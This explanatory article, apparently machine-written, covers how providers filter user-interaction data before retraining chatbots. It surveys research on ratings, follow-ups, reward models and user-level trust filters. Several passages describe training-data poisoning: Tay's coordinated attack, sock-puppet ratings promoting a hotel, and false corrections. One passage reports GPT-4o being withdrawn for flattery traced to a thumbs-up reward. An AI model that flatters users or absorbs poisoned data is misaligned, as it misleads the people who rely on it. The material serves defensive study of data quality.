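# Filtering training data for accuracy and bias in models that learn from user interactions

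## How a model learns from its users and what a filter does

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants train later versions of their models partly on records of how people used earlier ones. These records, called interaction data, consist of users' messages, the model's answers, and users' ratings and later actions. They contain information a developer cannot easily buy, such as users' corrections of mistakes. They also contain users' errors and prejudices, their leniency toward bad answers, and occasional attempts at sabotage. A filter is any rule or model that keeps, removes, reweights, relabels or repairs this data before the developer trains on it.

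### One conversation through an update cycle

Suppose a user who lives in Almaty asks a chatbot one January what time it is there when it is noon in London. The model answers 6 p.m., which was right until Kazakhstan changed its clocks in March 2024. The user replies that the answer has been 5 p.m. since the change, presses thumbs-down on the first answer, and leaves.

The provider stores all of this. The thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a judgement the user gave on purpose. The correction is implicit feedback, because the user wasn't rating the answer but a developer can infer from the message that it had failed. Later the developer turns the record into a training example, which is one interaction with a label, a score or a target text attached. The 6 p.m. answer might get the label "bad", or "5 p.m." might become the text the model should have produced. A filter then keeps, drops or changes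 the example. The developer trains on what is left and releases the new model to all users, whose conversations supply the next round. Each round is called an update cycle. It can take months, though Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has cut it to hours for some of its models.

The training step depends on the method. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights. Given "Instead of turning left, she turned", an untrained model continues more or less at random; after training on millions of sentences, it is likely to continue with "right" or "around". This first stage, pre-training, uses enormous amounts of general text. Anthropic calls the next stage post-training. Ratings and corrections fit most naturally there, although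 the company notes that it may use the same material at more than one stage.

Models learn from user data mainly through three methods. Supervised fine-tuning pairs a request with a target answer and adjusts the weights to make each word of that answer more likely. Preference tuning uses people's ratings instead of a target answer, making well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward signal, and training adjusts the weights to make answers with higher numbers more likely. The scoring procedure is often itself a model trained on human ratings.

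The damage a bad example does depends on how the model learns from it. Fine-tuning on the wrong answer "6 p.m." teaches the model to give that answer. A mistaken thumbs-up also makes the answer more likely, and it reinforces traits the answer shares with other popular answers, such as a confident tone. Mistaken ratings used to train a scoring model have the widest effect, because that model then scores answers no person has rated. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 and partly blamed a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

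Training on user conversations differs from a chatbot's memory. Many chatbots save notes about a user ("lives in Almaty") and add them to the model's input at the start of the next conversation. The notes don't change the model's weights and are used only for that user, who can delete them. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* treats memory and model training as separate settings, and Microsoft also separates them in its Copilot assistant. A false training example can mislead the model in conversations with everyone, while a false note affects only one person's. Deleting a conversation may also come too late to prevent this. Anthropic promises in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) to keep deleted conversations out of future training, but this doesn't change a model that has already trained on them.

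### Four faults a filter may look for

"Bad data" covers at least four faults. Content can be false, it can be prejudiced or unrepresentative of the people and subjects the model will encounter, it can be useless, or someone may have supplied it with hostile intent. Some content, such as a troll's racist lie, has several of these faults at once, but a single filter may not deal with all four.

A second user has a phone that missed the time-zone update. The retrained model now answers 5 p.m., but the user looks at the phone and insists that it is 6. The user is sincere and polite but wrong, and neither their tone nor their history reveals the error. The filter therefore has to compare the claim with evidence about the world, and correcting the example may be better than deleting it.

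Training data can be skewed even when every example in it is accurate. Suppose that most chats about Almaty come from travellers who truthfully complain that a taxi driver overcharged them. A model that trains on these chats will tend to bring up cheating drivers whenever someone names the city. An example-level filter, which judges each training example by itself, will rightly pass every complaint, because none is at fault individually. To correct the skew, someone has to look at the whole collection and then give the complaints less weight or add other conversations to balance them. An outright slur is easier to filter, because a filter can often recognise it in a single message, even though it may contain no factual claim to check.

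Useless content includes messages like "ok thx", ratings clicked by accident, and the same homework question submitted hundreds of times. It can be accurate and unbiased and still teach the model nothing. Simple rules about length and duplication remove much of it.

A hotel owner might open two hundred accounts and press thumbs-up on every answer that recommends his hotel. The hotel may be excellent and the answers accurate, but this is still poisoning, which means supplying training data in order to change what a model later says or does. A person who supplies bad data on purpose is a hostile user. A fact-check can't detect the poisoning if the answers are accurate. A user-level filter, which also uses the record of the user who supplied the example, might detect it, but it would have to pick out two hundred accounts that behave like one.

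### Tay

The best-known failure of a system that was supposed to learn from the public is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported that day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular users. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

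Microsoft apologised two days after launching its chatbot Tay. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company said it had done "a lot of filtering", user studies with diverse groups and stress tests before release. It had also run a sister chatbot, XiaoIce, for some 40 million people in China. Microsoft said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". It did not name the vulnerability or explain whether its filtering applied to what Tay posted or to what Tay learned. A system can have a lot of one kind of filtering and none of the other. The protection that outsiders could see applied to what Tay posted. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay had prepared replies on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police chokehold in 2014.

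Nobody outside Microsoft can say with confidence how Tay learned. Users' messages may have changed its weights or gone into a store of phrases that it reused, and in some cases Tay may only have repeated text on request. The tailoring that Fortune described sounds more like saved notes than retraining. If the weights changed, Tay lacked a filter on its training data, but if it was only repeating text, a check on its output would have been enough.

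Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) give the fullest early analysis in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to interactions, include Tay in that category, and argue that such software is always vulnerable in this way. Developers should therefore expect this kind of attack even if they cannot predict its form. Miller and colleagues also point out that Tay could not judge the credibility of the people talking to it, and that a program that could might not have learned what those users taught it. User-level filters are based on this idea, and Meta's researchers later tried them in work on BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from 2022.

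Their other practical proposal was human monitoring during the first day, which would have kept offensive messages from reaching the public and the attackers from knowing whether they had succeeded. This was feasible for Tay. At ten seconds each, its 96,000 tweets would have taken about 267 hours to read, or about eleven people reading at any given time over 24 hours. The approach does not scale to ChatGPT, which had 700 million users by August 2025, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

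Miller and colleagues worked from press reports and Microsoft's apology, without technical documents. They say it is unclear whether the developers knew of the weakness before release, how closely anyone was watching, and whether Microsoft acted on the tweets or on the outcry about them. They also assume that Tay rewrote its own program as it ran. The point about credibility doesn't depend on that assumption, because knowing who is talking helps against a poisoned phrase store as much as against poisoned weights.

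### What providers now say

Ten years later, companies routinely train models on consumer chats. King and colleagues read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025 and concluded that all six appear to train on chats by default, some without a way to opt out.

ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (13 March 2026). The setting that allows this training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business, education and API customers.

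Anthropic changed its terms in the autumn of 2025, giving existing users of its Claude chatbot until 8 October to decide whether the company could train on their new or resumed chats. It keeps those chats for five years if users allow training and for 30 days if they don't. Anthropic presents this as a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from asking permission to assuming it unless the user switches the setting off. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* also calls training the default. If Wheeler is right about the earlier terms, King and colleagues' finding fits the new policy better than the one in force in May 2025.

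According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in August 2026, whether Google trains on chats with its Gemini assistant depends on a setting called Keep Activity. In March 2025, the corresponding setting was on by default for adults. As of August 2026, Copilot users could opt out of training at any time. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives examples of what the company hopes to gain, such as models that learn from pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections and pick up colloquial phrases and local references. Meta's training data includes people's interactions with its AI features. Users in the European Union can object through a form, which Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

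A rating can override these settings. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* With Keep Activity off, Google collects the feedback and up to the last 24 hours of chats. People who opt out are therefore in the data only when they felt strongly enough to press a button, so some of the skew is there before any filter runs.

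The companies mostly describe privacy protection when they explain what happens to chats between storage and training. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training datasets. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, which describes no filter for accuracy or bias. The filters OpenAI describes for hate speech, adult content and spam are for material from the public web. Meta mentions removing duplicates and "low-quality content", a term it does not define. Google comes closest to an accuracy check. Its human reviewers look at a subset of chats, assess whether the answers were "low-quality, inaccurate, or harmful", and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later responses. But the reviewers are checking the model's answers, so they would not catch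 the man with the outdated phone unless one of them looked up the time in Almaty.

A California law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 but has drawn little detail about filtering from OpenAI or Anthropic. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists the twelve kinds of information that developers must publish, including whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and why. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define how much detail that means. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* contains one general sentence on processing, about techniques "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". Johnston compared the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* He judged Anthropic's the longest and in many ways the most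 detailed, but found almost nothing in it about how the company filters its data.

A company's silence about its filters is weak evidence that it has none, because, as Goodwin notes, many companies regard their methods of cleaning data as trade secrets. Outsiders therefore have to judge filters mainly from published research, which often uses smaller models and public datasets, and they cannot assume the same numbers apply to ChatGPT or Gemini.

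### Counting a filter's errors

A filter can keep a bad example, which is a false acceptance, or remove a good one, which is a false rejection. The number of each kind of error depends heavily on how common bad examples were before filtering.

Say a developer has 100,000 training examples, of which 2% are false. A filter removes 90% of the false examples and 5% of the accurate ones.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
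|---|---|---|---|
| False examples | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Good examples | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Recall, the share of false examples that the filter removes, is 90% (1,800 of 2,000). Precision, the share of removed examples that are false, is about 27% (1,800 of 6,700). The filter cuts the rate of false examples in the data from 2% to about 0.2%, but it also removes 4,900 good examples.

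The poor precision comes from the base rate, the proportion of false examples at the start. With base rate *p*, recall *r* and a share *f* of good examples wrongly removed,

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same filter's precision changes with *p*. If 20% of the examples are false, precision rises to 82%. If one in a thousand is false, which could easily happen with deliberate poisoning, precision drops below 2%, and the filter removes more than fifty good examples for each bad one. A report that a filter is "90% accurate" is therefore close to meaningless without the base rate. Precision also depends on whether it is measured on the removed examples or the kept ones. For the filter in the table, precision on the kept examples is 99.8%.

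The 4,900 lost examples are about 5% of the good data, and a large provider would hardly notice the loss if it were spread evenly. But if the examples come mostly from speakers of one dialect, losing them reduces coverage, which is the range of topics, languages, dialects, opinions and users that the kept data represents.

A developer can lose fewer good examples by treating removal as provisional. Reviewing the 6,700 rejected examples for two minutes each would take about 223 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 100,000, and could recover most of the good ones. The 200 false acceptances are harder to find because they are scattered among the 93,300 kept examples. A reviewer who reads 500 kept examples at random should expect to find about one false example, or about two if the filter's recall were 80%, and that difference is too small to tell the two filters apart.

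## Turning user reactions into training examples

A developer who wants to train on a user's reaction has to work out which answer it concerns, whether it is favourable, and what the model should have done instead. The user in Almaty made this easy by pressing thumbs-down and supplying the right time, but most reactions are harder to interpret.

### Ratings, follow-ups and actions

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains AI agents on whatever the user writes after each answer. It separates evaluative signals, which show whether the answer was good, from directive signals, which show how to change it. For the evaluative signal, a judge model reads the user's message and scores the answer +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. For the directive signal, the judge model checks whether the message contains a usable correction, as "you should have checked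 the file first" does and "thanks, looks good" does not. The system can therefore score every turn that gets a reply, but only some replies contain a correction.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest reaction to turn into a label because the user has already rated a specific answer as good or bad. But the user hasn't explained why. A thumbs-down on "6 p.m." could mean that the time is wrong, the user wanted an explanation, or the app was slow.

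Written follow-ups can supply the reason, but estimates of how often they contain feedback differ widely, even for the same data. Three papers study WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to sort 10,000 follow-ups and found 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neither. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted attempts to refine an earlier request as feedback, and these made up about 36% of follow-ups. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since rewording a question without complaining counts as feedback for Liu and colleagues but may not for Peng and colleagues.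 None of the papers counted ratings, so their figures don't show whether users rate responses more often than they write feedback.

The three groups agree that praise is rare. Jin and colleagues put it at 1.25% of all user messages and point out that satisfied users often leave without comment. Users who have given up also leave, and the log looks the same in both cases. Replies can be ambiguous too. One WildChat user asked for 20 summer-camp themes and then wrote "give me 20 more make them creative". Jin and colleagues treat this as a sign that the first 20 fell short, but the user may have liked them and wanted more.

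When users are finishing a piece of work, what they do can reveal more than what they say. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that programmers at Tencent Cloud eventually left in their files. When the editor requests a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the gap between these two blocks until the programmer changes either block or moves to another file. Whatever code is in the gap at that point becomes the target answer. A language model trims it to the piece the programmer needed when the suggestion appeared, and a separate check removes code with invalid syntax, passwords or malicious patterns.

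This method doesn't need users to rate or complain about anything, and it produces a lot of data. The product had over 10,000 daily users who each triggered an average of 273 requests a day, or about 2.7 million in total. Over five months of work on the pipeline, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. Still, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround rather than the best solution, and a programmer can accept a suggestion that later turns out to have a bug. The method also depends on users having something to finish, and they have no reason to edit a chatbot's answer to a question like what time it is in Almaty.

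### Five kinds of written feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted written feedback into five kinds. One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. After excluding conversations that were offensive or not in English, the researcher found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

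| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Each kind of user reaction supports a different training example. A correction indicates what the answer should have contained, while a complaint without a correction only marks the answer as bad. When a user rephrases a request, the model gives a second answer, and a developer can pair the two on the assumption that the later one is better. Requests for clarification are the hardest to use because people also ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer.

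To find such feedback automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the language model Mixtral-8x7B a description of the five kinds, followed by a conversation. They asked it to copy out the user's words that contained feedback and name the kind. A script then discarded any result whose words did not appear in the user's messages or whose kind was not one of the five.

On the hand-labelled conversations, the model returned 134 passages, and 58 of them matched the human reader's 101. Its precision was 43% and its recall was 58%. When a match also required the right category, precision fell to 28% and recall to 38%. The model never used the category for complaints without a correction, but it also never confused praise with criticism. Asking it to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 didn't help, because it gave more than 96% of the passages a 5. When the researchers removed the five categories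 from the instructions, the model returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human reader's.

Liu and colleagues ran a harder test in which the model had to label every user message after the first. With the original instructions, GPT-4o-mini found 27% of the feedback. Better instructions with worked examples raised this to 36% but lowered precision from 76% to 61%. A developer with millions of conversations can miss most of the feedback and still collect many examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted 173,859 from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The misses are a bigger problem if they fall mainly on one kind of feedback.

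Training on the extracted feedback helped, but most of the improvement came from training on chat answers of any kind. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 8,448 examples of praised answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers to the original's 78% of the time. A model trained on the same number of random chats beat the original 75% of the time, so choosing praised answers added about three points. Adding corrections and complaints as negative examples raised the win rate from 78% to 79%.

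### Repairing answers with follow-ups

Jin and colleagues use follow-ups to rewrite bad answers, in a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They keep users with at least three conversations, so that they can infer each user's preferences, and drop accounts with more than 100, which are often automated programs. They also drop conversations of more than ten turns, requests based on a popular template for generating image prompts, and everything not in English, which excludes many users. A language model then selects the users who give meaningful feedback and summarises each one's preferences in a short description called a persona.

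Suppose a user asks for advice and then asks for statistics to back it up. The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the follow-up to revise its first answer. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original the rejected one. Its instructions are to stay within safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise.

A separate reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores both answers in the light of the persona. The pair survives only if it meets four conditions:

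- The revision scores no lower than the original.
- The original scores at least −1.
- The two scores differ by no more than 1.
- The original has a length of at least 1,878 (the paper gives no unit).

Jin and colleagues chose the last three because very short or very poor answers, and large gaps between answers, often come from vague requests. That choice may be reasonable for essays and advice, but it works badly for facts. "6 p.m." is far too short to pass, so the correction from Almaty would never be used for training.

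The surviving pairs go into preference tuning, by a method called direct preference optimisation. With *p* for the probability that the current model gives an answer and *p*₀ for the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it, training increases the difference

[log *p*(preferred) − log *p*₀(preferred)] − [log *p*(rejected) − log *p*₀(rejected)].

The difference grows when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, or when the rejected answer becomes less likely. Both probabilities depend on the conversation and the persona. For requests without a useful follow-up, a second version of RLHI has the model write 64 answers, scores them against the persona, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

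Jin and colleagues tested the trained model on later conversations from 100 WildChat users, with OpenAI's o3 comparing each new answer to ChatGPT's original. Llama-3.1-8B won 32.5% of these comparisons before training and 52.0% after training on the rewrites. In a control experiment, the model rewrote its answers without seeing the follow-ups, and training on those rewrites gave a win rate of 46.3%. Rewriting without users' feedback therefore produced about 14 of the 19.5 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of following instructions, the follow-ups made almost no difference (35.2% with them and 34.7% without). In a small human study, ten participants preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama in 72.6% of comparisons.

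Filtering contributed much more. When the researchers left out the quality filter, the gain on the WildChat test fell by almost 90%, to 2.5 points. But the filter can also remove accurate corrections. If a user correctly changes "6 p.m." to "5 p.m." and the reward model scores "6 p.m." higher, the filter discards the correction, and no later step restores it.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. Some follow-ups may therefore complain about faults that the new answers don't have.

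### A reward model built from reactions

RLHI relies on an existing reward model, whereas Peng and colleagues train one, WildReward, directly on users' reactions. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers that paid annotators compared. WildChat normally has only one answer to each request, so WildReward learns to predict how satisfied the user was with that answer.

A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, assigns each follow-up one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement, or clear satisfaction. It is supposed to choose neutral when the evidence is weak. Before discarding the neutral cases, Peng and colleagues relabel a neutral message as positive if it closely resembles one within two turns that expressed approval. This added 12,310 examples, increasing the number of positive examples by 29%. The assumption held in 90% of the 20 cases they checked.

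When a user's message is unclear, the judge model's instructions allow it to assess the answer itself and label it positive if it is good or a rejection if it is poor. Some labels therefore reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessment rather than the user's, and WildReward learns those assessments, including any factual errors in them. Peng and colleagues don't report how many labels were produced this way.

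The final dataset has about 186,000 examples, with scores from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). Training uses ordinal regression, which respects the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each answer the model estimates three probabilities, that the user's level *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the reward is

*R* = 1 + P(*y* > 1) + P(*y* > 2) + P(*y* > 3).

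If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6.

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, some almost nine times its size. The scores are percentages of correct choices between answers.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
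| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward leads on two of the seven tests, both relevant to accuracy. The hard part of RM-Bench checks whether a model scores the factual answer higher despite misleading differences in style and length, and the PPE correctness test measures factual accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers, which trains the reward model not to score answers higher just for being long. They also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B, whose average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. Training with ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised it to 60.4.

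Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such complaints and corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the dataset. In a test of the smaller WildReward-4B, the corrections raised the share of harmful requests for which it preferred a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. They also lowered the share of harmless requests for which it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal, from 97.0% to 72.0%. Peng and colleagues emphasize the first change, but a developer would have to weigh it against the second.

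### Rescoring an answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels, reward models and rewritten answers. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), shows the model the user's follow-up and measures how much that changes the probability of each word in the original answer. The score for a word is

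log *p*(word | context, follow-up) − log *p*(word | context).

The context is the conversation so far, including the part of the answer that comes before the word. To calculate the first term, the researchers insert the follow-up into the user's request, describe it as a future message and tell the model to let it guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new at this stage. Training then makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. (Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks.)

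In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or NO. The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Without the follow-up | With the follow-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.41 |
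| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Given the complaint, "YES" is still a good start, but a comma after it is now very unlikely because the answer should have ended there. The comma therefore gets most of the penalty. The probability of "is" after "YES, water" hardly changes, because that word is almost certain whatever the user says later. A thumbs-down would have penalized the entire answer, including the correct "YES".

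Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of dissatisfaction, correction or revision. The conversations contained about 50,000 follow-ups. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
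|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and the paper gives no error margins for them. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. Selecting conversations with feedback helped. When trained on random conversations instead, Qwen3-8B improved less and scored slightly lower on two tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same WildFeedback answers was far worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Many of those answers came from an older model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

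SDPO has a built-in filter against irrelevant messages. In another example, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then writes "What is 27\*4?" Knowing the follow-up gives the model no reason to word the email differently, so the two probabilities for each word are nearly equal and the difference between their logarithms is close to zero. The researchers saw this pattern in a set of examples with unrelated follow-ups, but some words the model had been unsure about got slightly positive scores, so a change of subject can count as weak approval.

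This method doesn't protect the model from a confident but false correction, because a correction is relevant to the answer whether or not it is true. When the first Almaty user corrects "6 p.m.", the probability of "6" might drop from 0.9 to 0.1, for a score of −2.2. If the user with the outdated phone then insists on 6 and the probability of "5" drops by the same amount, the score is again −2.2. The formula measures only how much a follow-up changes the probability of the model's answer and has no term for whether the follow-up is true. A false correction therefore produces almost no update only if it barely changes that probability.

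Making a model resist corrections wouldn't solve the problem of false ones, because the model would also learn little from true ones. True and false corrections are hardest to tell apart when they concern facts that changed after the model's original training, since the model has the least information for checking them. These are also the facts for which user corrections are most useful.

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test false factual corrections. After training on WildFeedback, Qwen3-8B scored about the same as before on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but that doesn't show what would happen if the training data contained many false corrections on one subject. The researchers acknowledge that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They suggest, but have not tried, adding principles to the prompt that contains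 the follow-up. These principles might tell the model to disregard unsupported claims.

### Corrections for everyone and preferences for one

Even accurate feedback can be wrong for other users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. This feedback is sincere and clear, and it counts as a correction in the 2024 taxonomy. But a model that learned from it to answer every pasta request with a vegan recipe would serve most people worse.

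To separate the two, the researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question. It classified 47.9% as feedback that should. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of the classifications judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, but lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. So roughly half of the feedback in ordinary conversations may be unsuitable for training a model that everyone shares.

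The feedback that passed helped models repair their answers, which is relevant to a dispute over whether user feedback is too noisy to learn from. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem the user had raised in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. These figures come from a judge model that agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations. An answer also counted as fixed if it addressed the feedback, so adopting a user's false correction could count as a success.

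Removing personal feedback is the simplest option, but it discards useful information. A developer could instead relabel the example by moving the preference into the request, so that the vegan recipe becomes the target for "Give me a vegan pasta recipe". RLHI does something similar by showing the model the user's persona during training. The model can then learn what suits a certain kind of person rather than what suits everyone. This matters for style as well as diet. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 49.9% preferred long, informative answers and 36.0% preferred concise ones. A single model trained on all their reactions without personas would probably drift toward the more common preference.

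SDPO can quickly adapt a model to one person. In a simulation with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. This speed is useful if each user has a separate copy of the model, but in a shared model it lets a few persistent people change the answers that others get.

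A filter that separates personal from general feedback doesn't check whether the general feedback is true. It would drop the vegan request but keep the false correction from the user with the outdated phone, because a claim about the time in Almaty concerns everyone who asks.

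## Deciding which users to trust

One thumbs-down on a good answer could be a slip, an honest disagreement or sabotage, and the user's other ratings can help show which. Suppose that one user in ten is hostile, that hostile users rate answers wrongly 80% of the time, and that everyone else does so 10% of the time. The chance that a user is hostile is then 47% if their first rating is wrong and 98% if their first three all are. After three wrong ratings, a developer has good reason to distrust their next one before checking it.

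This calculation assumes the developer knows which ratings were wrong. Nobody can check millions of ratings, so a user-level filter needs something to compare them with. Researchers have tried a classifier's predictions, other users' ratings, and choices between a strong model and a weak one.

### SafetyMix

SafetyMix, a benchmark from Meta, tests the first of these on telling safe chat messages from unsafe ones. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They started with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled. Half were ordinary, and the other half were hard for a classifier to judge, such as insults without swear words. The researchers then invented users who each supplied about ten labelled messages. Half of these users were "helpers", who wrote ordinary messages and labelled them correctly, and the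 other half belonged to one of six hostile or careless types. Each training set had only 200 messages, from roughly 20 users.

The main filters all begin with cross-validation:

1. Split the training examples into several parts.
2. Train a classifier on all the parts except one. Ju and colleagues used a pre-trained model with 128 million parameters.
3. Have it predict the labels in the part it has not seen, and repeat until every example has a prediction.
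4. Compare each prediction with the user's label.

Example-level removal drops every example on which the classifier and the user disagree. Whole-user removal drops everything from users with whom the classifier disagrees more often than a chosen threshold. The combined filter first drops users above the threshold, then any remaining examples on which the classifier and the user disagree. Ju and colleagues trained a new classifier on the remaining examples and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, giving safe and unsafe messages equal weight. The table shows its error rates.

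| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Example-level | Whole-user | Combined | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Flip 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Flip 80% of labels, hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Label carelessly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
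| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Send only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

When some users flipped labels, the combined filter cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, while example-level removal cut it to 19%. Even perfect removal left an error rate of 8%, because the classifier then had fewer examples to learn from. Removing whole users worked less well than judging each example alone, because it also discarded the fifth of their messages that the label-flipping users had labelled correctly.

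The combined filter did better because it found more of the bad examples, 83% compared with 68% for example-level removal. Its precision was slightly lower, at 54% compared with 57%, so nearly half of what it removed was good. Losing those good examples is reasonable when half of all users are hostile. But when every user was a helper, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

The soft score avoids an all-or-nothing decision about the user. For an example *x*, it is

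score(*x*) = α*f*(*x*) + (1 − α)*g*(the user's other examples).

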